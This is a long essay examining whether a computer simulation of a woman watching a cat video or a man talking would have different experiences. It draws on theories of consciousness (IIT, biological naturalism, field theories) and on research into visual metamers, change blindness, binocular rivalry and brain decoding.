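IIT, however, conflicts with the idea that the program and the path through its states together determine the experience. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small networks that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. They have the same outputs and the same diagram of overall states and transitions, but their cause-effect structures differ. According to IIT, two machines could therefore follow the same path through the same diagram and have different experiences.

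### The two videos according to IIT

None of these researchers discusses a simulated person watching two videos, so applying their results to this case is an inference. Many of the computer's memory cells would hold different values during the cat video than during the video of the man. IIT takes a complex's state into account, so some of the computer's tiny complexes might have slightly different structures in the two runs. IIT therefore allows for some difference in experience.

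But none of these complexes, which Tononi and Boly call "ontological dust", would be rich enough to support an experience of a cat, or of a man talking about his garden. No single subject would be hungry in both runs and see a cat in one. If the inference is right, the simulated woman has no experiences, so the claim that she has very different experiences in the two runs is false.

The size of a difference in the hardware also need not match the size of the difference between the videos. Suppose an engineer rebuilt the memory to store every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and adjusted the other circuits to suit. The simulated brain would watch the cat exactly as before, but every memory cell would be in the opposite state. Switching from the cat to the man would change the memory less, because many cells would stay as they were.

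### The unfolding argument

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which sets out an earlier version of IIT, compares two networks that give the same outputs for at least four time steps. The first is recurrent, so its signals loop back. The second is an unfolded version of the first and has no loops, like the circuit that Kanai and Ma describe. According to the theory, only the recurrent network is conscious.

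In 2019 Doerig and colleagues used unfolding to argue against any theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure regardless of its outward behavior. If someone unfolded a living viewer's brain for the length of a one-minute video, with one layer for every ten milliseconds, the unfolded brain would need 6,000 layers. When shown the cat video, it would say "a cat", just as the viewer would.

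Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do, and the unfolded brain would say and do the same things as the original. So this kind of evidence could never show that the original brain was conscious and the unfolded one was not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or impossible to test scientifically.

Albantakis and Tononi accept that a system without feedback can in principle perform any computation, though building one may not be practical. They see this as a reason to separate what a system does from what it experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that an experimenter could still tell a system with feedback from one without it by interfering with their parts. They are right, but this test shows only that one system has a feedback loop. Kanai and Ma leave open whether the loop matters to experience, and to find out, the experimenter would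 still have to rely on what the systems report.

Supporters of IIT can also say that they test the theory on healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, and then extend it to harder cases. Scientists often extend theories in this way, but an unfolded brain and a computer are both very different from any case that anyone has tested.

The unfolding argument weakens IIT's case against the simulated woman having experiences, but it doesn't show that she has them. If we can't use reports to tell whether loops matter for experience, we also can't use them to tell whether she experiences anything when she says "a cat".

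### Moving a brain into a computer

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) adapts Chalmers's example to IIT. Tiny robots in a person's brain send each neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which works out the neuron's response and sends it back. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them, so the brain's physical loops gradually disappear. The person behaves normally throughout, but IIT implies that their experience fades until almost nothing is left.

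Shanahan imagines that this happens to Tononi without his knowledge. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still argues for IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection. The real Tononi would then have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

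In another version, someone tortures the twin and then switches the biological neurons back on, updated so that Tononi remembers the torture. According to IIT, he would remember pain that nobody felt. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before the neurons come back on. Someone who really believed IIT should take the money, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would. This may show only that people are cautious, since someone who was 95% sure of IIT could reasonably turn down $10,000 to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured.

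Suppose a living woman goes through a gentler version of the same procedure, in which she watches the cat video while the computer does the work of her brain, and then gets her neurons back. She would remember the cat and the string, or the man and his garden if she had watched the other video. According to IIT, her experience of remembering would be real, but she would have had no experience of watching.

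Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. People don't measure their Φ before they claim to be conscious, and Shanahan argues that the value of Φ plays no part in causing the claim. Functionally equivalent causes lead the twin to make the same claim. It is unclear why Tononi would know that he is conscious while his twin would be mistaken.

Tononi and Boly would probably reject Shanahan's account of the causes. They distinguish predicting what neurons will do from identifying causes, and they hold that a person's experiences, not her neurons, cause her decisions. On that view, a living woman says "a cat" because she experienced one, while the computer produces the same words for other reasons. But adding experience to predictions based on the neurons would not make them more accurate, so this answer will mostly persuade people who already accept IIT.

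### What the simulation is supposed to lack

Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the relevant structure it lacks. Calling the simulation "virtual" does not identify that structure. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, argue that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star would not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison works only if simulating consciousness, like simulating mass, does not produce it. If consciousness depends on how a system's parts are organised, a computer might have the right organisation. Tononi and Koch also accept that the physical computer is as real as a brain, so the question is what causal structure the computer has.

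The calculation by Findlay and colleagues identifies something the computer lacks, but Kanai and Ma question two of the assumptions behind such calculations. One is that a computer's units are its hardware elements. They suggest that IIT could instead be applied to units that each combine several hardware variables, which might describe the machine's own organisation better. Marshall and colleagues considered larger units, but only ones that satisfy IIT's requirements.

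Kanai and Ma also question the rule that a system is conscious only at the scale with the highest φs. If a system could be conscious at more than one scale, a simulation might have experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever was true of its transistors. They claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on the rule, not that the rule is false. But the argument for the rule seems weak. Its supporters derive it from the fact that an experience has definite limits, such as the edge of the visual field, but two subjects at different scales could each have an experience with definite limits.

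### The biological view

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not rule out conscious machines or life that isn't based on carbon, but he thinks a conscious machine may have to be more like a living thing than ordinary digital computers are.

Part of his argument is that computation leaves out some properties of brains. For a computation in Alan Turing's sense, only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. An experimenter could pause the simulated woman for an hour between two frames of the cat video without changing her later answers. In a brain, exact timing might matter, and so might continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells. Digital computers can approximate such processes but generally can't reproduce them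 exactly.

Seth also mentions functions that require particular materials, such as digestion, blood circulation and metabolism. If consciousness depends on metabolism, it may be more like digestion than Chalmers thought when he contrasted the two. Even if the program modeled in detail how the woman's cells burn sugar, it would not burn any sugar itself.

On this view, switching from the cat to the man wouldn't change what the computer experiences, because the computer isn't alive during either video. Seth allows that some aspects of the mind may be computational even if consciousness is not. The simulation might therefore recognise the cat and talk about it without experiencing anything.

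The biological view is less specific than IIT about why experiences differ. A living woman's metabolism might be almost the same during both videos, even though she would see a man in one and a cat in the other. Perhaps being alive is necessary for any experience, and something else, possibly neural computation, determines which experience it is. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation would fail if it lacked a biological process that consciousness requires. But they ask what that process contributes, and listing things that brains do and computers don't does not answer that question.

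### The electromagnetic-field view

Some people go further than Seth and identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field. Active neurons produce electric and magnetic fields that overlap in space. On this view, a person's experience is a continuous region of the field, and the region's shape determines how the experience feels. A living woman's field would have a different shape while she watched the man than while she watched the cat.

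A computer could calculate those shapes, but it would store the results as numbers in scattered memory cells. The computer's own field would have a different shape that depends on its chips and wiring. On one version of the view, the computer would still have some experience, because everything physical does, and its experience would be whatever goes with its own field.

Changing the video would change the currents in the chips, which would change the electromagnetic field and perhaps the experience. The computer might then have different experiences in the two runs, but they would not be experiences of a man and a cat. The difference would depend partly on where the computer stored its data, so moving the simulation to another part of the memory while the same cat video played might change the experience as much as switching to the video of the man would.

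Supporters of this view can argue that the laws connecting physical shapes to experiences are probably fairly simple. Any rule for deriving the shapes in the woman's simulated field from the currents in a computer would be enormously complicated, so they doubt that experience follows one. Kanai and Ma would instead look at how the computer's parts respond to interference. They leave open whether an ordinary computer's parts would respond as a brain's do.

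If the brain's field affects its neurons in ways that no digital computer can calculate accurately enough, the simulation would eventually behave differently from the living woman, so it would not be an accurate simulation of a person. But if the computer can calculate these effects, the field view faces a problem like the one Shanahan raises for IIT. The simulated woman would say she had seen a cat for the same functional reasons as the living woman. If the simulated woman's words do not come from an experience of a cat, it is unclear why the living woman's words would.

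A supporter can reply that each of us knows our own experience directly and can reasonably expect creatures with similar biology to have similar experiences, whereas a simulation's words are poor evidence of experience. This reply may explain how the living woman knows that she saw a cat, but it does not explain why her reports match her experience.

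## Why a difference between videos is not a difference between experiences

If computational functionalism is right, the simulated woman experiences what a living woman would, so she also misses what a living woman would miss. People often fail to report large changes in front of them, and sometimes what they see changes although the picture doesn't. An experimenter therefore can't work out how different the two minutes felt by measuring how different the videos are.

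### Different images that look the same

Colour gives the simplest case. A single wavelength of light can look exactly like a mixture of other wavelengths, as Isaac Newton noted. People see colour with three classes of cone cell in the retina, so two lights that have the same effect on each class look the same, however much they differ physically. Such lights are called metamers. If the simulated woman's screen replaced a light with one of its metamers, her simulated cones would respond exactly as before, and the two trajectories would stay identical.

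Spatial detail has metamers too, because vision gets coarser away from the centre of gaze. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2011 model that treats this coarseness as a kind of averaging. The model covers an image with overlapping windows, which get wider with distance from the point of gaze, and calculates statistics of the texture inside each window. A computer then generates new images that have the same statistics but are otherwise scrambled. In the original test, four people could not tell two of these generated images apart as long as each window was no wider than about half its distance from the point of gaze.

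Some researchers took this to mean that people experience only a texture-like summary of whatever they aren't attending to. But the four participants had never compared a generated image with the photograph it came from. Two patches of random noise are also hard to tell apart, although neither looks like a photograph. Wallis and colleagues therefore showed people three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked for the odd one out. When the set included the original photograph, people easily picked the odd one out at the window size from 2011. For pictures of things like gravel and fur, the windows had to shrink to about 0.36 of their distance from the point of gaze before the images looked the same. For scenes with faces, text or buildings, the estimate was about 0.22.

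Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, found altered images that people could not tell from the original. Eight observers saw a large grey picture for a fifth of a second, then a blank screen, then the picture again with its left or right half replaced, and had to say which half had changed. In one set of images, the replacement matched only the original's average brightness in each window. In a second set, it also matched the amount of contrast at several orientations and levels of detail. Observers did no better than chance once the windows shrank to about 0.016 times their distance from the point of gaze in the first set, and about 0.06 times in the second. These images still differed greatly from the originals in mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

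Such metamers work only while the viewer looks at the point they were made for, because the distortions are obvious when she looks straight at them. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so the experimenter would have to keep redrawing the picture around her gaze throughout a minute of video.

Metamers also show only which differences between videos leave the experience unchanged. Broderick and colleagues compare this with colour, where matching experiments show which lights look identical but not whether blue looks more like green or red. Similarly, an experimenter with a complete list of metamers for the cat video would still not know how much the experience of seeing the cat differs from that of seeing the man.

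### Changes that people could have seen

People also miss changes that are easy to see once someone points them out, which psychologists call change blindness. In the flicker task, a picture alternates with an altered copy until the viewer finds the difference. *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance* describes a version with 36 pairs of images, which showed each image for 600 milliseconds and a grey screen for 100 milliseconds in between. The grey screen hides the flash of movement that would otherwise reveal the change. Even when a whole object appears and disappears, viewers who are actively searching for the change often need ten seconds or more to find it, according to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*. At the timings above, that is about seven showings of each version.

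Inattentional blindness is the failure to report something unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known example, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people counted the passes in a film of a basketball game while a woman with an umbrella or someone in a gorilla costume walked among the players. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, participants missed the intruder 46% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Neisser and Becklen that used overlaid transparent films, 79% of participants missed a woman with an umbrella.

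Later experiments have reproduced the effect, though the rate varies widely. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, had people count how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. When the shape was black or white, like the squares, 57% of the people shown it said they had noticed nothing new, compared with about 29% when it was bright orange or green.

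A gorilla takes up only part of the screen, but Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, changed most of what people could see. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets and let them look around filmed scenes naturally, such as an orchestra rehearsal. The first four scenes were ordinary. The fifth began in full colour, but after seven seconds the colour started to fade from everything outside a circle around the point of gaze. The fade took five seconds, and the surroundings stayed grey for the remaining eight. The headset tracked people's eyes, so the coloured circle followed their gaze. The circle's size differed between four groups of 40 people.

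| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice the grey |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A degree is about a centimetre at arm's length, and the smallest circle covers less than 5% of the visual field. Afterwards the researchers put people back in the same scene and told them what had happened. They could all then see the grey clearly, so the eye's weaker colour vision at the edges does not explain the result. Attention made a large difference. In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the trick looked for the grey, and on average they could detect it until the coloured circle reached a radius of about 37.5°.

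In a small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies some of the colour. Twelve people studied several scenes and later turned their heads towards a view that had lost its colour outside a central circle. Those who had just seen a neighbouring part of the same scene noticed the grey 33% of the time, and those who had seen a plain grey image never did. Each group had only six people, so the result may mean that two people noticed in one group and none in the other, which is weak evidence at most.

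The simulated woman could take the colour test without an eye tracker, because the experimenter could read the direction of her gaze from the simulation's state. If the screen filled her view, the experimenter could show her the cat in full colour in one run and remove the colour from the surroundings in another. The inputs would differ over most of the screen, but she might well describe both videos in the same words.

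### One picture, two experiences

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube. Someone who keeps looking at it sees first one face in front and then the other, although the drawing doesn't change. Researchers get a similar effect, called binocular rivalry, by showing a different picture to each eye. What the viewer sees alternates between the two pictures, although both are shown the whole time.

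Tong and colleagues scanned viewers' brains while a picture of a face competed with a picture of a house. According to *Atypical responses to faces during binocular rivalry in early glaucoma*, activity in a brain area that responds to faces tracked when viewers saw the face, and activity in an area that responds to places tracked when they saw the house. The two areas responded in the same way when the researchers replayed each viewer's sequence by actually changing the picture. In these areas, a change in what the viewer saw came with much the same activity whether or not the screen had changed.

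Recordings from individual human neurons support the same conclusion. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* describes recordings from 78 neurons in patients' visual cortex while a picture of a face competed with a picture of a place. In three of the four electrode arrays for which the paper reports this comparison, the activity showed, about a second and a half before the patient pressed the button, which picture the patient would report. Part of that interval is presumably the time it takes to decide and move a finger.

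What a person sees also depends on the state of their brain just before a picture appears. In *Predicting Visual Consciousness Electrophysiologically from Intermittent Binocular Rivalry*, Britz, Pitts and Michel showed each eye a different pattern for 600 milliseconds at a time, with dark gaps in between. More activity in the right parietal cortex during the last 50 milliseconds before the patterns returned predicted that the viewer would switch to seeing the other pattern. There was no such increase before switches that the researchers made on the screen.

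This fits the formula for the simulation, in which the next state is F(s(t), a(t)). When a picture doesn't change, a(t) is the same at every step, but s(t) can still change, and the experience can change with it. Two runs from the same saved state would switch between the two ways of seeing a Necker cube at the same moments. If the experimenter changed the random seed, or started one run when the woman was more tired, the switches might come at different times. She would then have different experiences of identical videos, but any measure based only on the videos would give a difference of zero.

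### Whether people saw what they did not report

Someone who failed to report the grey surroundings may not have experienced them. Or she may have experienced them but forgotten before anyone asked, or experienced them in a way that never reached the parts of her mind that handle attention and memory. Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate these possibilities. They favour the first, because it would be surprising for people to forget immediately that nearly everything had turned grey, and because earlier experiments designed to distinguish blindness from forgetting supported blindness.

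The philosopher Ned Block has made the best-known case that people experience more than they can report. He separates the felt side of consciousness from what he calls access, the availability of information for things like reasoning and decisions. He relies heavily on an experiment by Sperling, which *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?* and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* both describe. Sperling briefly showed people an array of twelve letters. They usually said they had seen all of them but could name only three to five. When the letters had vanished and a cue then picked out one row, people could name most of that row, whichever row it was. Information about every letter must therefore have outlasted the display. Block concludes that people experienced all the letters in detail but could report only a few.

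Brown (2014) replies in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* on behalf of the higher-order-thought theory, which holds that an experience is conscious because the person has a further thought-like state that represents her as having it. On this kind of theory, the brain can store the shape of every letter without the person experiencing every shape. She might experience only some rows of letters until the cue arrives, which would be enough for her to say sincerely that she had seen them all.

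Both sides accept that the information survived, so Sperling's result doesn't decide between them. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* reports Overgaard's more cautious view that experience could in principle go beyond access, but existing data don't show that it does, and showing it would be very hard. This seems right, because if a person can't report part of an experience, more careful questioning won't reveal it.

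More careful questioning can show, however, that people sometimes know more than they first report. In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues flashed an unexpected red line to the left or right while people judged the arms of a cross. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 64% of these people correctly guessed which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a larger version, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. The researchers also asked the usual question of people who had been shown no extra object, and found that participants in general leaned towards answering "no".

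Some of the people who "missed" the gorilla may therefore have had a faint or uncertain glimpse of it. But 64% is not far above chance. It could result if 27% of those who denied seeing the line knew where it was and the rest guessed, or if all of them had a little information. In either case, a correct answer might come from information that the person never experienced, so these results narrow the dispute but don't end it.

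Nartker and colleagues needed more than 25,000 people across their experiments, partly because nobody can be surprised twice by the same trick. The experimenter could surprise the simulated woman as often as necessary by reloading her saved state and changing the random seed, and could ask her a different question each time. Her answers would show very precisely what she was able to report, but Block and Brown could agree on every figure and still disagree about what she had experienced.

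The disagreement affects how large a difference is. If experience includes only what a person has some access to, a woman who noticed no grey had almost the same experience in the colour run and the grey run. If it includes more, her experiences may have differed across most of her visual field. In *What is visible across the visual field?* (2021), Haun applied a detailed model of human vision to natural scenes and found no large qualitative difference between the centre and the edges in how colourful or sharp they were. This gives some support to the idea that there is a lot of colour to experience towards the edges. Rosenholtz argues in *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) that vision at the edges keeps a great deal of useful information, and that many of the tests people fail are simply difficult. On her account, poor performance is weak evidence of a poor experience. But a model can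 show only that the brain has the information, which again both sides can accept.

### A shifted cat and a man

Suppose the experimenter makes a copy of the cat video with every frame shifted one pixel to the left. On the monitor that Broderick and colleagues used, a pixel spans about a fiftieth of a degree, or a fifth of a millimetre at arm's length. If the picture jumped by a pixel halfway through, the woman might notice the movement. But if she saw only the original in one run and only the copy in the other, she almost certainly couldn't tell which was which.

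Mean squared error can nevertheless be large for this pair. Suppose pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, and the cat is lying on a blanket with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. After the shift, light and dark stripes have swapped places, so each blanket pixel changes by 0.6. If the blanket fills a tenth of the frame, it adds 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036 to the error. Painting the whole blanket 0.5 grey would change each pixel by only 0.3 and add 0.009. Removing the stripes therefore adds a quarter as much error as shifting them by an amount too small to see.

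Suppose the man and the cat were filmed against the same wall in the same light, with the same blanket in the same place. They occupy the same fifth of the frame, and the pixels there differ by 0.3. The error between the two videos is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, so the cat video is at least twice as far from its own shifted copy as it is from the video of the man. These numbers are contrived, and the measure would put many real pairs of videos in the sensible order, but it isn't guaranteed to.

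Mean squared error overstates the change in the shifted cat because it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, while a viewer recognises a stripe wherever it falls. Averaging over windows, as the metamer models do, would mostly fix this, because a shift of one pixel hardly changes the average over a window many pixels wide. But the models still match the very centre of gaze pixel by pixel, so the shift would count in full there.

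Averaging over windows helps much less when comparing the videos of the cat and the man. The woman sees a person in one video and an animal in the other, and she understands what the man is saying. No comparison of brightness captures that. Mean squared error also leaves out the sound and does not depend on the order of the frames. If the experimenter shuffled the frames of both videos in the same random way, the average error would stay the same, even though the man's gestures and the cat's leaps would have disappeared.

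Physical differences still have some effect on experience. In the flicker experiment with 36 pairs of images, both the contrast in the changed area and the area's importance to viewers influenced change blindness. Importance depends on both the viewer and the picture. If the man said that his garden was not for sale, instead of for sale, a woman who hoped to buy it might spend the rest of the minute disappointed.

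Even the one-pixel shift might affect the simulated woman indirectly. It would slightly change the activity of some simulated cells, and these changes might grow. Forty seconds in, she might start thinking about her phone call in one run and keep watching the cat in the other. The two minutes would then feel different, but hardly because of where the stripes were. To allow for this, the experimenter could run the original cat video many times with different random seeds and see how much the runs differ. Only a larger difference between the two videos' runs would be a reason to think the change of video mattered.

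## How much of the experience changes

Even if the two videos' runs differ by more than random drift would explain, the simulated woman's experiences of them could have a lot in common, because she is the same hungry woman in the same chair both times. Whether the experiences are very different depends on how much of each minute's experience comes from the screen and how much comes from the state she was already in.

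For a living viewer, the two minutes might go something like this:

| Part of the experience | Man speaking | Cat playing |
|---|---|---|
| Sights | A face, a moving mouth, hands | Fur, paws, sudden leaps |
| Sounds | A voice | Scuffling on a carpet |
| Meaning | His tomatoes failed this year | The cat nearly has the string |
| Emotion | Mild boredom | Amusement |
| Thoughts | Her own empty flowerbeds | A cat she had as a child |
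| Point of view | One place, facing the screen | The same |
| Layout of the visual field | Left and right, up and down, sharpest in the middle | The same |
| Body | Hunger, the pressure of the chair | The same |
| Mood | A little restless | Much the same |
| Sense of self | This person, with this past | The same |

Some of the things this table lists as unchanged could change a little. The cat might cheer her up. If the man looks into the camera, she may feel that he is talking to her. Her bodily feelings will match only if the experimenter gives the simulation the same signals from her stomach and skin in both runs.

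Half of the rows change, but we can't conclude that half of the experience does, because nobody has found a natural way to count its parts. If we count hunger, the pressure of the chair, the warmth of her feet and other bodily sensations separately, the experience looks mostly constant. It looks mostly new if we instead split the man's face into eyes, nose, mouth and beard.

The parts also differ in how much they matter to her. If the experimenter asked what the minute was like, nearly all of her answer would be about the man or the cat. She might not mention the chair, which she may hardly have felt. Such background sensations could be a large part of her experience if Block is right that people experience much more than they can report, and a small part if he is wrong.

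### What films change in the brain

Recordings from living viewers are relevant because an accurate simulation would go through the same patterns of activity. The areas that respond to faces, for example, would be more active while the man was on the screen. But people can recognise thousands of kinds of things, and the brain is too small to have a separate area for each.

Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012), in *A Continuous Semantic Space*, looked for a more efficient arrangement. They scanned five people watching two hours of film, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They labelled what was on the screen with 1,364 nouns and verbs from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which other things. From these labels they inferred another 341 broader categories, since a scene that contains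 a dog also contains a canine. Then, for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), they estimated how much each of the 1,705 categories raised or lowered the signal. The predicted response to a scene is the sum of the effects of all the categories in it.

One voxel on the inner surface of the brain responded to people, rooms and verbs of communication, so the talking man would probably activate it. It also responded to carnivores, which include cats, so it might not distinguish the two videos well.

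Other voxels would. Huth and colleagues looked for the main ways in which the effects of the categories varied across the cortex, and found four dimensions that most of the viewers shared:

- things that move, such as people, animals and vehicles, versus things that don't
- people and communication versus everything else
- people and man-made things versus nature, especially animals
- living things versus non-living things

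The man and the cat would be close together on movement and life, but far apart on communication and nature. So the brain's response to the man should be most like its response to another man talking, less like its response to the cat, and least like its response to an empty sky.

These four dimensions leave out a lot. Huth and colleagues tried to match brain responses to the film segments that had caused them. They chose the right segment 76% of the time using all 1,705 categories, but 49% of the time using only the four dimensions. Guessing would have been right 1.9% of the time.

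The categories predicted activity to a statistically significant degree in 22% of the voxels in the cortex. The other 78% could also differ between the two videos, because a list of objects and actions leaves out most of what a film contains, including what people in it say. According to *Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions*, activity can repeat from one viewing to the next across the whole visual cortex and the networks for attention and eye movements. *Rethinking Naturalistic Movie Neuroimaging Through Film Form*, a review, adds that films reliably engage systems for emotion, memory and social understanding.

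Speech probably accounts for much of the difference between the two videos. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* reports that when people listen to stories, word meanings correspond to overlapping patterns of brain activity, mostly in areas that combine several senses. While the man talks, each sentence would change these patterns. The cat video has no speech, so the only words would be those in the woman's own thoughts.

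### Rebuilding a film from a brain scan

Researchers can also work backwards from brain activity to the film. Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues were the first to do this with fMRI, in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies* (2011). They fitted a model to each voxel in part of the visual cortex to predict its response to any clip. They then compared a viewer's responses with the predictions for a large collection of other clips, and averaged the 100 clips that matched best, according to xcorr's blog post *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011). Averaging blurs the image, but many of the results recognisably resembled what the person had watched.

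Newer methods use AI video generators. *NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best results so far on a standard set of scans. Its program uses the scan to estimate the outline of the main object, the things in the scene, a description in words and a blurry version of the video. A generator then turns these into a clear video. In a test of whether the video shows the right kind of thing, the program scored 87.1% with two possible answers and 27.9% with fifty. Guessing would score 50% and 2%. A method from 2018 scored 16.6% with fifty answers.

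Wang and colleagues warn that a generator can invent convincing details when the scan contains little information. A reconstruction of the cat might have whiskers only because cats usually do. To check that their program was using the scan, they deleted the data from one brain region at a time. The deletions tended to matter most in the regions that each clip had activated most. This is good evidence that the program depends on the right parts of the brain, but it can't show which details came from them.

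Current methods would struggle with some of the most important parts of the two videos. *SemVideo* (2026) explains that an fMRI signal combines several seconds of brain activity, so fast movements such as the cat's leaps are hard to recover. *fMRI2Face* (2026) reports that faces are reconstructed less consistently than natural scenes.

Recordings of individual neurons avoid some of these problems. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026), in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, rebuilt ten-second films that mice had watched. They used a program that predicts neural activity from a video, and adjusted a video until the predicted activity matched the recording. The correlation between the pixels of the rebuilt films and those of the originals was 0.57.

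Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*, instead used a video generator to rebuild two-second clips from recordings of 7,863 neurons in one mouse. A rebuilt clip was closer to the one the mouse had watched than to a different clip in 81.4% of comparisons, compared with 54.1% for the best older method they tried.

Accuracy reached 92.8% with 116,705 neurons, but another program had predicted these neurons' activity from the videos. Replacing about 13% of the predictions with real recordings lowered accuracy to 92.0%, and using recordings from the wrong clips lowered it only a little further, to 91.1%. The 92.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work with real recordings from that many neurons.

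These results show that different films reliably cause different brain activity, but not how much of the activity differs. Suppose that 10 neurons out of 1,000 fire only during the cat video, and the other 990 behave identically during both videos. A decoder could tell the videos apart every time, although only 1% of the neurons responded differently. The maps by Huth and colleagues show that real responses to films are more widespread, but we couldn't tell this from a decoder's accuracy.

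### Brain activity that hardly changes

Other experiments suggest that much brain activity stays about the same whatever a person or animal is watching. *Small modulation of ongoing cortical dynamics by sensory input during natural vision* (Fiser, Chiu and Weliky, 2004) reports recordings from the visual cortex of awake ferrets as they watched a film of natural scenes, watched a film of random noise, or sat in the dark. Both films only slightly changed how the firing of neurons was correlated across different places and times, even in adult ferrets. The researchers concluded that what an animal sees mostly triggers and adjusts activity that the brain's own circuits produce.

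The study measured only correlations between pairs of signals, so more complicated patterns might have changed more. Neural firing matched the structure of the film better in adult ferrets than in young ones.

Another reason for caution is that some activity that seems to come from inside the brain may be a response to a picture moving on the retina. Neurons respond differently when an animal sees the same picture again, and researchers have often attributed this to the brain's internal activity. In *Active sensing explains cortical variability and improves visual information*, Ressmeyer, Rowley and colleagues (2026) tracked the tiny eye movements that marmosets make even while they look at one spot. These movements accounted for most of the variation in how the neurons fired. A moving picture can't explain the activity that Fiser and colleagues recorded in the dark, where there was no picture.

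In humans, the best evidence for stability comes from *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018). The researchers scanned nine people in ten sessions each, at rest and during four tasks, none of which involved watching a film. They divided the cortex into 333 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. Neuroscientists call the resulting pattern of correlations a functional network.

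Gratton and colleagues then measured how similar these networks were. Networks from different people, tasks and sessions had an average similarity of 0.56, on a scale based on correlation. Coming from the same person added 0.52, and also coming from the same task added another 0.26. Networks from the same person and session were only 0.05 more similar than networks from that person's different sessions. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* also reports that what people share and what is specific to each person contribute about equally.

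By these figures, two networks from one person doing one task have a similarity of about 0.56 + 0.52 + 0.26 = 1.34. Changing the task removes 0.26, or roughly a fifth. The simulated woman sits and watches a screen in both runs, so her two networks might be even more alike than one person's networks from two different tasks.

But it would be wrong to conclude that four fifths of her experience stays the same. A network records which regions rise and fall together, and it leaves out what they are doing at any particular moment. Suppose that two regions have these levels of activity over four seconds:

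| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Man speaking | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4 |
| Cat playing | 4, 1, 3, 5 | 8, 2, 6, 10 |

Region B is always twice as active as region A, so the correlation between them is perfect during both videos. But each region's level of activity differs between the two videos at every second. If the experience depends on these levels, it could change completely while the network stays the same.

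Mood gives some real evidence for this. *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect* reports that people's daily mood explained less than 3% of the variation in their networks, and in some analyses none at all. A good day feels very different from a bad one, so a measure that hardly registers mood isn't a good guide to how much experience changes. (The result would mean less if the participants' moods hardly varied.)

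None of these experiments tested whether the part of the network that is specific to the woman produces her sense of being this person. A researcher could use the network to tell her apart from other people even if it had nothing to do with how she seems to herself. Some of the steady activity may also belong to processes that she never experiences.

So the brain evidence doesn't settle what fraction of the experience changes, and I doubt that "fraction" has a clear meaning here anyway.

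It does fit a more modest answer. Almost everything the woman is paying attention to would be different, but much of the background would not. So "very different" seems a fair description of what the two minutes were like for her, but a less fair one of everything she felt.

### Programs that predict brain activity from a video

Researchers have built programs that predict how a brain would respond to a video. The experimenter could try the two videos on one of these today.

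Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, made one for mice, using recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortices of 14 animals. The program has four parts:

- The first uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out its view of the screen.
- The second uses its running and the size of its pupils to estimate how alert it is.
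- The third, called the core, combines this information and finds patterns in the video, including patterns that unfold over time.
- The fourth turns these patterns into a prediction for each neuron.

The researchers trained the core on eight mice and then reused it for others. With the shared core, they needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to get a typical correlation above 0.65 between predicted and actual activity, on a scale where 1 is the best any program could do given the noise in the recordings. Without it, they needed more than an hour. The program could also predict responses to things that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. *OmniMouse* (2026) describes a larger effort of the same kind.

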